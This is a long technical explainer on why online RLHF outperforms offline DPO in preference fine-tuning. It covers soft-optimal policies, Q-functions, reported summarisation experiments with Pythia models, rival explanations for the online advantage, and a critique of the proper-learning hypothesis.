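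Getting that number requires multiplying the probabilities of complete answers, because the reference also affects which endings are likely after each first token. Using the first tokens alone gives the wrong result. The reference favours 0 over 1 by 2 to 1 and the earlier soft-optimal policy favours 1 over 0 by 10 to 7, which together would give 1 a probability of 10/24, or 42%. The theorem therefore needs its extra condition, because a network that can represent two policies may not be able to represent the policy that comes from multiplying them.

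The condition is very demanding for a real language model. In the ICLR version, Swamy and colleagues state it for sets, so Π must contain every policy that is optimal among all conceivable policies. When the dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers, the optimal policies include ones that behave arbitrarily on the rest, and no network of practical size could represent them all.

### Fresh samples when learning from demonstrations

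In the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also prove that a variant of SPIN with a linear loss has the same average update as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SPIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the current policy as the rejected one. The average updates match even though training on these pairs seems as if it should teach the policy something about its own mistakes.

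One part of the update raises the log probability of the demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning. The other part lowers the log probability of the policy's own samples, and it averages to zero because it penalises every sample by the same amount. For example, suppose the first token is 1 with probability 10/17 and 0 with probability 7/17. If training slightly raises the probability of a 1, the log probability of a 1 rises at a rate of 17/10 and that of a 0 falls at a rate of 17/7. Weighted by how often each token occurs, the rise and the fall are both 1, so they cancel.

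This result doesn't assume that the sets match, but it holds only on average and only for the linear loss. A finite batch of samples adds noise, and under a loss like DPO's, which weights pairs unequally, the terms generally would not cancel.

### Why a policy's logits are not rewards

Even if rewards and policies correspond exactly, one could be easier to learn than the other. To see how, we need to look at how a policy computes probabilities. At each step, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits to probabilities with an operation called softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

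In the three-token language, the logits for the first token could be ln 10 for a 1 and ln 7 for a 0. These are the logarithms of the total weights in the table. In general, the soft Q-function of a prefix s and a next token a is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)), where the sum runs over all complete answers y that begin with s followed by a

In reinforcement learning, the Q-function measures the total future reward to expect after taking an action. The soft version adds a bonus for variety. Four answers remain possible after an initial 1, and two of them are good, so Q is 2.30 even though no answer has a reward above 1.39.

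Q equals the reward only at the last token. After 01, a final 1 has a Q-value of ln 4 and a final 0 has a Q-value of 0, which are the rewards of 011 and 010. At the first token, the reward does not yet distinguish between answers, but the Q-values already depend on everything that could follow.

Rafailov and colleagues use this to correct the slogan that a language model is secretly a reward model. They show that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function. Adding the same number to every logit after a given prefix, such as 5 to both ln 10 and ln 7, does not change the probabilities. It does change the Q-values and the token-by-token rewards they imply, but not the predicted preferences between complete answers.

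The log probabilities also divide the credit for an answer between its tokens. Measured against a fair coin, the tokens of 111 score 0.16, 0 and −0.92, so the third 1, which makes the answer wrong, gets the lowest score. Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The model's scores dropped at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, even though it had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. They describe this as qualitative evidence, and it comes from a few examples.

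They also tested whether searching for more probable text amounts to searching for a higher reward, as the theory predicts. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. With five beams instead of one, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests over-optimisation.

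### Easy in one direction

Computing a policy from Q-values takes one softmax per token, but computing Q-values from a reward is a planning problem, because the value of an early token depends on all the ways of continuing. The standard method works backwards from the endings. After 01, the possible endings have weights 1 and 4, for a total of 5. After 00, the total is 2. The total after 0 is therefore 7, and adding the 10 for the other branch gives 17. Each step uses the soft Bellman equation, in which the Q-value of a token is any immediate reward plus the logarithm of the total weight at the next prefix.

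Blondel and colleagues compare the number of operations needed to convert logits to rewards and rewards to logits. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of up to T tokens, recovering the reward of an answer from the logits takes about V × T operations, while computing the logits from an arbitrary reward takes about V^T. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and the 53-token limit that Swamy and colleagues set for summaries, these come to 2.65 million and about 10²⁴⁹ operations.

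Swamy and colleagues conclude that a local reward model does not avoid the difficulty of learning to generate. Its parameters are those of a Q-function, so fitting it to comparisons means learning the results of that planning from the data. RLHF can instead learn only the reward and plan afterwards, as in the maze.

This argument explains how two equivalent representations can differ in difficulty, but it does not show that they need different amounts of data. The V^T computation is for converting an arbitrary reward explicitly, which a network that learns from examples never does. Blondel and colleagues point out that a next-token predictor that fits its training data perfectly has already learned the necessary lookahead. The amount of data needed depends on how complicated the finished policy is, and that policy can be simple even if calculating it explicitly takes a long time.

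### Rewards with and without a short policy

The three-token policy has a simple result. Although the table has seven rows, the rows for 01 and 10 are the same, because the policy needs to know only its position and how many 1s it has written. For answers of n tokens with a reward of ln 4 for exactly k 1s, the total weight after t tokens, c of them 1s, is

W(t, c) = 2^(n−t) + 3 × (number of ways to place k − c 1s in n − t positions)

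The probability that the next token is 1 is W(t+1, c+1) / W(t, c). With 20 tokens there are over a million prefixes but only 210 combinations of position and count, and this one-line formula applies to all of them. A learner that favours short descriptions might therefore find this policy from comparisons without learning the reward first. The example shows that rewards and policies are different objects, but not that one takes much longer to describe than the other.

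A large gap requires a reward that is easy to compute on a finished answer but gives no easy way to judge an unfinished one. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that such cases exist if some problems in NP have no polynomial-size circuits, which the argument about generator circuits also assumed. The paper constructs scores that a program can compute quickly for any complete string, but whose next-token probabilities are NP-hard to compute or even approximate. No matter how much training data it had, an autoregressive model could represent these probabilities only if its running time or number of parameters grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

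For example, a prompt might contain a logical formula with n variables, and the answer's n tokens set each variable to true or false. The reward is 2n · ln 2 if these values make the formula true and 0 otherwise, and computing it takes one pass through the formula. If some answer makes the formula true, the soft-optimal policy writes such an answer with probability at least 1/(1 + 2^(−n)), which is over 99.9999% for 20 variables. A compact policy that did this would solve an NP-complete problem almost every time, which the assumption rules out for long enough formulas.

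A hard search problem makes the soft-optimal policy complicated only if the reward is large enough, relative to β, to make the search worthwhile. If just one of the million possible answers were correct and it earned a reward of only ln 4, the soft-optimal policy would be almost the same as tossing coins, which is very easy to describe.

Lin and colleagues argue that hard cases are common in language, such as logical inference and aligning the phrases of two sentences. But their proof concerns the worst cases as strings get longer, so it does not establish whether the quality of a 53-token summary is more like a count or a logical formula. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of RLHF's advantage depends on the answer, because if simple rewards usually had equally simple policies, a learner that favours simplicity could find those policies without first training a reward model.

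## The measured advantage of online training and five explanations for it

Swamy and colleagues found a large difference between the two routes in an experiment that came close to the assumptions of the equivalence theorems. If the theorems described practice, the difference would have been small. Before giving their own explanation, they examined five others, most of which other researchers had proposed in 2024.

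### A controlled comparison

The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the training comparisons came from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The models were the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At each size, the offline DPO policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Both were then trained for one epoch, or full pass, on the same 92,900 comparisons.

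For online DPO, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy before the online run began, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst. Online training here therefore means that the policy learned from its own summaries, but it did not generate new ones as it changed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts, judging accuracy, coverage and coherence. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, across three training runs with different random seeds.

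| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | no run |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

One epoch of offline DPO involves the same number of policy updates as online DPO from the supervised model. Online training scored 6.4 points higher at the smaller model size and 5.9 points higher at the larger. Online DPO from the offline policy should be compared with two epochs of offline DPO, and it scored 7.1 points higher at the smaller size. The larger size has no two-epoch control.

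A win rate near 50% measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points from the sampling of posts. The difference between the two online runs at the larger size is therefore too small to interpret, but online training did better in all three matched comparisons. These comparisons match human data and policy updates but not total computation, because online training also requires training a reward model and generating 25 summaries per post.

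Swamy and colleagues also tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored well above the results in earlier papers. To check that online training was not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they calculated a measure that does not involve GPT-4o. It combines how well a policy's log probabilities predict the human comparisons with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved this measure too. The advantage of online training largely disappeared only when, to test their own explanation, they changed the task to two-word summaries or scored summaries by word overlap.

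### Fresh answers from the policy

Feedback may be more useful when it concerns answers the policy is likely to write. A policy learns little from a comparison between two summaries by other models if it would never have written either one. Tang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, after rejecting several other explanations.

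Swamy and colleagues respond that the labels on fresh answers derive from the old comparisons, so by the data processing inequality they contain no new information. They add that someone with the reward model could calculate the best policy without drawing any samples.

This argument is theoretical and leaves out the limits on real training. That calculation would take far too long for real summaries. A training run makes at most a few thousand updates, and sampling directs them towards answers the policy might write. This could help a great deal without adding any information.

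The main experiment compares offline pairs, which contain other writers' summaries labeled by humans, with online pairs, which contain the policy's own summaries labeled by the reward model. Because both the writer and the labeler differ, the experiment cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of who wrote the summaries, the same reward model has to label both sets.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model for European languages, first on its own answers and then on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. In both cases, the same reward model scored 64 answers per prompt, and they paired the best answer with a much lower-scoring one. They conclude that the benefit depends on the answers coming from the model being trained.

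Their results give this conclusion only moderate support. When they trained EuroLLM-9B on seven languages together, its average score on a set of language tests rose by 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 points with aya-3B's, though aya-3B's answers gave the better result in Danish and Italian. When they trained on one language at a time, the difference was clearer in Italian, where the score rose by 3.6 points with EuroLLM-9B's own answers and fell by 0.5 with aya-3B's. But aya-3B is also a smaller model, so its answers may have been worse as well as unfamiliar.

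The same paper separates the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of generating new ones during training. Zhang and colleagues call their main method offline because it uses a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained wrote those answers and a reward model scored them, much as in Swamy and colleagues' online runs. When they instead generated new answers throughout training, the Danish score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started, while the fixed set raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that repeated sampling let the policy exploit the reward model's errors. They tested new answers only in Danish, with 16 per prompt instead of 64, and describe the result as suggestive.

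### Keeping close to the reference when data are thin

Offline methods may also do worse because they cannot control what a policy does outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) makes this argument. The KL penalty is averaged over answers the policy writes, whereas offline DPO trains only on answers in the dataset.

The three-token language illustrates the problem. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the eight answers the same probability, and the only data are comparisons of 101 with 100, in which 80% of people choose 101. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when 101 is four times as probable as 100. One policy that minimizes the loss gives 101 and 100 probabilities of 20% and 5%, and each of the other six answers 12.5%. Another policy that minimizes it gives 101 and 100 probabilities of 4% and 1%, and 111 the remaining 95%.

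Offline DPO does not favour the first policy over the second, because both have the same loss, even though their KL divergences from the reference are 0.05 and 1.86. A method that sampled from the second policy would draw 111 almost every time and could penalise it. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods need a dataset that covers every response the policy could come to generate, while online methods can work with less coverage.

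Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but give four reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty calculated from fresh samples to DPO does not completely close the gap.
- SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online training also wins on some tasks where staying close to the reference matters little.
- Their own offline and online runs used the same regulariser.

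The last reason is weak. The formula was the same, but Song and colleagues argue that its effect depends on which answers it is applied to. In the online runs, the DPO loss compared answers that the policy was likely to write, so it could restrain the policy on those answers. The first reason is much stronger because it concerns runs that applied the missing penalty directly and still fell short.

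Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found in *Humanline* that changing how offline training uses the reference model can remove the gap. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions, using offline data from other models and online data from the policy, all labelled by the same reward model. With DPO and two other training methods, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones. Labelling the offline data with a reward model was therefore not enough to close the gap.

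They then made two changes to offline training. After each step, they replaced the reference with the policy from just before that step. They also limited the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48, so tokens with ratios outside that range didn't influence the update. With both changes, offline training matched online training for all three methods. Updating the reference produced most of the improvement but was not enough on its own.

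This helps to explain the original gap in that experiment. The online runs already reset their reference about every 32 steps, while the ordinary offline runs never did, so part of the apparent benefit of fresh answers may have come from updating the reference. Updating the reference cannot explain Swamy and colleagues' first-stage result, because offline DPO and online DPO from the supervised model used the same fixed reference.

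The method also depends on the offline answers being fairly probable under the starting model. Training on the least probable quarter of the data gave significantly worse results. In that quarter, the average log probability per token was between −1.03 and −0.36, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%. Offline data may therefore need to resemble the policy's own outputs to work well.

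When Liu and colleagues drew new samples 64 times less often in training on mathematics problems, accuracy on the test problems stayed at 59.3%. This is further evidence that training does not need a constant supply of new answers, although a program checked the answers throughout.

Their explanation of why the changes work is more speculative. According to prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles, people systematically misjudge probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues argue that good training methods reproduce these distortions. They assume that findings about gambles with money also apply to text, but the changes could work even if that assumption is false.

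### An easier optimisation problem

Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that offline training has to escape additional local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change improves, even though better settings exist elsewhere. But they compared offline DPO with online PPO, which differ in their loss functions as well as their data.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the same number of online pairs could make optimisation easier, because they use the DPO loss in both cases. But the difficulty of minimising a loss also depends on the data. A reward model applies a single rule, whereas people disagree with one another and one person may be inconsistent. The best and worst of 25 summaries may also differ more clearly than a typical pair in the human dataset. Zhang and colleagues cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who attribute the gains from preference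 training to the difference in quality within each pair.

The equivalence theorem assumes exact optimisation, and one epoch of offline training evidently fell short of it, since a second epoch raised the win rate by 2.5 points at the smaller size. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation was equally imperfect in online and offline training. They gave both the same number of updates, but that many updates may get closer to the optimum on one dataset than on another.

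They tested a more precise version of the idea. For some problems, extra data can reduce the computation needed to find a solution even when the data contain no new information. A Sudoku with more digits filled in is easier to solve, even if the original digits already determined the answer. Fresh answers labeled by a reward model might help in the same way.

To test this, they added the posts from the supervised fine-tuning dataset, had the policy summarise them, and labelled the summaries with the reward model. This nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 at the smaller size and from 60.8 to 61.2 at the larger. Both gains are well within the sampling error.

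The result shows that more redundant data did not help much once the policy already had a pair for every post in the original dataset. The original pairs may still have helped. A more informative test would reduce the online dataset and measure how quickly the advantage disappears.

### Wider data for reward models

The best public reward models learn from a broader mixture of comparisons than developers usually use for offline DPO. If reward models can use varied data better than policies can, two-stage training would gain more from the same comparisons. The Reddit dataset is varied in this way because its summaries come from many policies.

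Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is correct for some problems. In the maze, a reward model can learn from any comparison that a successful walk wins, but a policy needs comparisons that cover every square.

To see whether the same applies to summaries, they built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o chose the better one. If wide data caused the online advantage, the advantage should have shrunk with this dataset.

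At the smaller size, offline DPO on this dataset won 56.8% of comparisons with the human summaries, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%. This gain of 8.4 points is close to the 9.6 points from the same step on the original data. This experiment did not include a run with two offline epochs, but in the original experiment the second epoch added only 2.5 points. Wide data are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain from the online round.

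By contrast, the other online run, online DPO from the supervised model, scored 58.8%. This was just 2 points above offline DPO, compared with a 6.4-point advantage on the original data. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both runs now trained on the supervised model's own summaries, and the online run merely replaced GPT-4o's labels with ones predicted by the reward model.

That account of the result is fair, but the result also supports the first explanation. Most of the online advantage in that comparison disappeared once the offline data came from the starting policy. The labels may explain some of the change, since GPT-4o now supplied the offline training labels as well as the final judgements. Even so, the experiment is better evidence against the importance of wide data than against the importance of a policy's own answers.

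### Better judgement of unfamiliar answers

A reward model may remain accurate on answers unlike those in its training data, while a policy trained on the same comparisons does not. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods are better at reaching high-reward answers outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues point out that this helps only if the reward model scores those answers accurately. Other researchers found in 2024 that the local reward model inside a DPO policy generalises less well than a global one.

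Those two models differ in two ways, however, because DPO's score also depends on a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore trained a third model, a local reward model without a reference policy. They measured the likelihood each model assigned to people's choices in held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. Guessing would give a likelihood of 0.5.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
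|---|---|---|
| Local, with a reference (DPO) | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local, without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The global reward model did best at both sizes, even though these comparisons were of a familiar kind. Most of its advantage over DPO came from removing the reference, especially at the larger size, where this added 0.053 and making the score global added 0.012.

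The global model was also trained with a learning rate ten times higher than the local ones and batches half the size, so it made larger updates and twice as many of them. Swamy and colleagues chose the low rate because it produced better DPO policies, but it may not produce the best local reward models. Likelihood also depends on the size of the score differences, so a model could rank answers correctly and still do poorly if it predicts preferences that are too close to even.

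Best-of-N avoids the last difficulty because it uses only the ranking. Swamy and colleagues applied each reward model to up to 25 summaries per post, drawn from the supervised model or the offline DPO policy. For large enough N, reward models with higher likelihoods also had higher win rates. Even DPO's own score improved the results when it was used to select among the DPO policy's summaries, so it could identify better answers than the policy usually generated, although the global reward model was considerably better at this.

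These results agree with the fifth explanation, and Swamy and colleagues do not claim to have refuted it. They object that it does not explain why global reward models would already do better than local ones on familiar comparisons when both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to local reward models' greater reliance on particular tokens, while Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the function a global model has to learn.

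Global reward models also had an advantage in more recent experiments. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used Pythia models of the same two sizes on comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced the human labels with those of a larger reward model, so they knew the true preference probabilities exactly. Three rounds of online DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. The global reward model estimated the true probabilities more closely than the DPO policy did and judged newly generated answers more accurately. But its target was the output of another reward model, which may be easier for a reward model to imitate than human judgement is.

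Zhang and colleagues then tried to give offline training the benefit of a reward model without generating new answers. Their method, DP3O, trains the policy on the original pairs but also uses the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer each answer. A recorded choice shows only which answer won, whereas an estimate of 80% also indicates how strong the preference is. They report that DP3O performs about as well as online DPO run over several rounds and takes about 42% less time to train.

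That result suggests that the reward model matters more than fresh answers. It is hard to reconcile with the *Humanline* experiments, in which offline training stayed well behind online training even though a reward model had labelled its data. One difference is that those labels recorded only which answer won in each pair, not how strongly it was preferred. Another is that DP3O can fit its reward model using a separate helper language model, which may contain information about good answers that is in neither the policy nor the comparisons.

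## The claim that a simple reward model narrows the search over policies

Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF gains its advantage when it fits the reward model, and that the policy's fresh answers only serve to turn that model into a policy. They suggest that people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, which a network can learn from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write good answers. Training the policy against the reward model then requires only computation. They call this proper policy learning, a term from learning theory, but the idea of learning a reward first is older and comes from research on imitation.

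### Inverse reinforcement learning

A driving program can learn from an expert by behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly by maximum likelihood. Alternatively, it can infer what reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward from optimal behaviour. They considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A driver's reward might be to arrive quickly without hitting anything, whereas the driver's policy has to cover every arrangement of traffic.

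Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Later methods therefore add assumptions. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With ten features, the learner has only ten weights to estimate, even if the resulting policy is complicated, such as one for driving a car. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an entropy-based version as the most popular. RLHF's formula for the soft-optimal policy comes from the same line of work.

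Not all of this carries over to language models. A robot can learn through practice how its surroundings respond and how to recover from its mistakes, but when a language model picks a token, the software just appends it, and the model normally cannot delete a bad one. Modern reward models are also so large that they lose the advantage of having few weights. Swamy and colleagues therefore need another reason why learning the reward should take less data.

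### Proper and improper learning

The textbook illustration uses logical formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins terms with OR, and each term joins variables or their negations with AND. One with three terms is

(a AND b) OR (c AND NOT d) OR e

Suppose an unknown three-term formula over 20 variables labels examples "yes" or "no", and a learner has to predict the labels of new ones. Each variable can appear, appear negated or be absent in each term, so there are at most 3⁶⁰ formulas. The finite-class bound gives about 690 examples for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

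A proper learner must return a member of the class that contains the target, here a three-term DNF formula. An improper learner, as Chan (2019) defines it in *Proper vs Improper Learning*, may return something else. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) explain in *The computational complexity of learning* that this can help because a larger class can have more structure and be easier to search.

The larger class in this case is 3-CNF, which reverses the roles of AND and OR. A 3-CNF formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three variables or negations with OR. Any three-term DNF formula becomes a 3-CNF formula if we take one item from each term in every possible way. The formula above becomes

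(a OR c OR e) AND (a OR NOT d OR e) AND (b OR c OR e) AND (b OR NOT d OR e)

To learn a 3-CNF formula, a computer can start with every possible clause and delete each one that is false on some example labelled "yes". It never deletes a clause of the true formula, so the remaining clauses together fit all the data.

The 20 variables and their negations make 40 items, which gives 40³ = 64,000 clauses. A formula can include or omit each clause, so the class has 2^64,000 members and the bound rises to about 444,000 examples. This count treats reordered clauses as different. Removing duplicates and clauses that are always true leaves 9,920 clauses and lowers the bound to about 69,000 examples, which is still a hundred times the number that suffices for the proper class.

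The proper learner needs fewer examples but more computation. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz report that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn three-term DNF formulas unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for NP-complete problems. The proof encodes a graph as a set of examples. A three-term formula fits the examples if and only if the graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Each term corresponds to a colour. The improper learner only has to check 64,000 clauses against 444,000 examples. These roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁰ checks would take about half a minute at a billion per second.

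Swamy and colleagues suggest that for language models this trade-off may favour proper learning. Human comparisons are expensive, and it is often easier for a developer to buy more computation than to collect more comparisons.

### The argument and its premises

In their account, offline DPO is the improper learner, because it chooses among all the policies a network can represent. RLHF is the proper learner, and its class consists of the policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. The proper-learning hypothesis rests on three premises:

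1. The reward behind people's preferences is simpler than its soft-optimal policy.
2. Neural-network training finds simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network can represent both.
3. Reinforcement learning finds the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward without much loss.

If all three hold, RLHF in effect chooses only among policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards, so it should need fewer comparisons than a method that chooses among all policies.

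The three-token language shows how a simple reward model narrows the search over policies. Suppose the learner considers only four rewards, each of which gives ln 4 to answers with exactly k 1s and 0 to the rest, for k from 0 to 3. The only data are comparisons of 101 with 100, in which 80% of people choose 101. The average loss is 0.50 for k = 2, 0.69 for k = 0 or 3, and 1.33 for k = 1, so the learner picks k = 2. The soft-optimal policy for this reward writes 011 and 110 as often as 101, although neither appears in the comparisons. Offline training over all policies does not have this constraint, so it could fit the same data with a policy that nearly always writes 111.

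The four-reward learner is right only if people care about the number of 1s. If they instead like answers that begin and end with 1, then 111 is a good answer, and the learner wrongly gives it a low probability. Restricting the search saves data only when the restricted class contains a good approximation to the truth.

### Theorem 3.1

Swamy and colleagues also prove that restricting the rewards is equivalent to restricting the policies. Let R_sim be any set of rewards, and let Π(R_sim) contain, for each of them, the policy in Π closest to the soft-optimal one. Theorem 3.1 compares two procedures:

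- RLHF fits the best reward in R_sim to the comparisons and then finds its soft-optimal policy.
- Restricted offline training fits the best policy in Π(R_sim) to the comparisons directly.

Both give the same policy, or the same set of policies if there are ties, provided that Π contains the exact soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. The theorem uses an entropy bonus and no reference policy.

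In the proof, Z cancels as it does in DPO, so a soft-optimal policy and its reward predict the same choices. Each of the four rewards therefore has the same loss as its policy, and the best reward corresponds to the best policy.

The two procedures can return different policies if Π is too small. Suppose again that the policy must write a 1 with the same probability p at every position. The closest such policy has p = 0.561 for k = 2 and p = 0.637 for k = 3. RLHF still fits k = 2 and returns the policy with p = 0.561. Restricted offline training compares only the policies, each of which predicts that a fraction p of people will choose 101 over 100. Since 0.637 is closer to the observed 80%, it returns the policy made for k = 3, where the reward favours 111.

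The theorem in the 2025 version of the paper also assumed that the log probabilities of the best restricted policy are a reward in R_sim. The ICLR version requires only the condition on Π. That condition is weaker than the matching sets required by the earlier equivalence theorems, because the network doesn't have to represent the soft-optimal policies of complicated rewards.

The theorem holds for any set of rewards R_sim, including a set of very complicated ones, and it does not establish how many examples are needed for learning. The saving in data depends entirely on the premises.

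The theorem's condition also limits how much P versus NP can support the hypothesis. The theorem does not apply to a reward that checks a logical formula if no practical network can represent that reward's soft-optimal policy. The hypothesis requires policies that are hard to learn from comparisons but that a network can represent and reinforcement learning can find. The maze is a good example.

### Why offline training cannot easily do the same

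If the benefit comes from searching a smaller set of policies, restricting DPO to that set would be simpler than using a reward model. But Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than fitting a simple reward and then optimising it.

Shrinking the policy network doesn't narrow the search in the same way, because it favours simple policies rather than policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In the maze, going left at every square is a very simple policy that reaches few goals. A developer could instead extract the local reward from a policy's token probabilities and penalise the policy if that reward is complicated. But this needs a measure of how complicated a reward is, and the natural test is whether a reward model can learn it easily, so the developer would still need a reward model.

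DP3O, the offline method that trains on a reward model's estimates of preference, comes closer, but it still fits a reward model first. It also applies the estimates only to recorded pairs, so it does not determine what the policy does elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues mention reinforcement learning on answers from other policies as a direction for future work. That might remove the need for fresh answers, but it would still require a reward model.

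### Whether the reward is simpler

Modern reward models are large, but they can still satisfy the first premise, which Swamy and colleagues need to hold only for the learned function. The number of parameters limits what a network can represent, but does not measure the complexity of what it has learned. For example, a network with a billion parameters can learn to count 1s. Swamy and colleagues also cite experiments in which much smaller reward models select summaries about as well as larger ones.

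A more difficult objection is that neither network is trained from scratch. The policy and the reward model both begin as copies of a language model that already writes fluent summaries, so each only has to learn a change from the comparisons. If people mainly want summaries to mention more of a post's main points, a small change to the policy might be enough, and it might be as easy to learn as the corresponding change to the reward model. The two changes can be equally simple even if a complete summariser is far more complicated than a complete judge of summaries. The hypothesis is about learning from comparisons, so it depends on the complexity of the changes, and an argument about complete rewards and policies does not establish it.

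### Whether training favours simple functions

Researchers broadly agree that large networks often generalise well even though they could fit the training data in many worse ways. They do not agree on why. Swamy and colleagues list several accounts:

- Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.
- Network architectures favour functions that vary slowly as the input changes.
- Deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.
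- The number of examples needed depends on a measure of complexity that takes the data into account.

They argue that the hypothesis does not depend on which account is right, because in practice a larger network than necessary often does not need more data. This reply only partly succeeds, because the hypothesis requires the stronger claim that a simple function needs fewer examples than a complicated one. The 2025 version says that large networks learn shallow circuits without requiring more samples. The ICLR version makes the stronger claim that they learn shallow circuits from fewer samples than deep circuits.

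The accounts also differ on which functions are simple. A very short program can determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the function varies as quickly as possible. Gradient descent often fails to learn it for long strings. A reward could likewise be simple to describe and still take many comparisons to learn. The premises support the conclusion only if "simple" means the same in both. Swamy and colleagues define a simple reward as one that a shallow circuit can compute, and such rewards are not necessarily the ones that training favours.

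The bias, whatever it is, also affects offline DPO, which favours simple policies and so does not treat all policies in Π equally. RLHF therefore has an advantage only if, under this bias, the target is simple as a reward and complicated as a policy, which is true of the maze but perhaps not of the counting rule. The argument thus depends mostly on the claim that rewards are simpler than policies.

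### Whether reinforcement learning finds the right policy

No real training run finds the exact soft-optimal policy. If reinforcement learning stops early, the policy it returns may not be optimal for any simple reward, and the restriction no longer holds exactly. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation was equally imperfect online and offline, but this does not resolve the problem, because the proper-learning hypothesis depends on the second stage succeeding.

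In the second stage, online DPO fitted the policy to roughly 92,900 new pairs, about as many as offline DPO used, and could return any policy in Π. Under the hypothesis, this stage was therefore improper learning again, with labels from the reward model instead of people. It is not obvious why this many reward-model labels should be enough to determine a good policy if a similar number of human labels is too few.

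One possible answer is that the reward model had scored about 2.3 million summaries to select those pairs. The labels were also more consistent than human ones, and the policy had written the summaries itself. All three are plausible reasons why the second stage succeeded, but the last two match two of the rival explanations, that cleaner pairs make optimisation easier and that a policy learns more from its own answers.

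The premises are also in tension. The more planning a task requires, the more complicated its policy can be relative to its reward, and the larger the advantage the hypothesis predicts for RLHF. But more planning also makes it harder for reinforcement learning to find that policy. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on such tasks, including extended conversations and robotics, but this follows only if reinforcement learning still works well on them.

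### Whether "proper" is the right word

The idealised version of the argument assumes that the target policy is soft-optimal for a simple reward and that RLHF always returns a policy of this kind. Under these assumptions, RLHF is a proper learner for the class of such policies, while offline DPO is an improper one because it may return any policy in Π.

In practice, nobody specifies the class of simple rewards, R_sim. A proper learner of three-term DNF formulas cannot return a formula with four terms, but a reward model can learn a complicated function if that fits the training data better. Training at most makes simple rewards more likely, so fitting the reward model is itself improper, because it searches a class much larger than R_sim.

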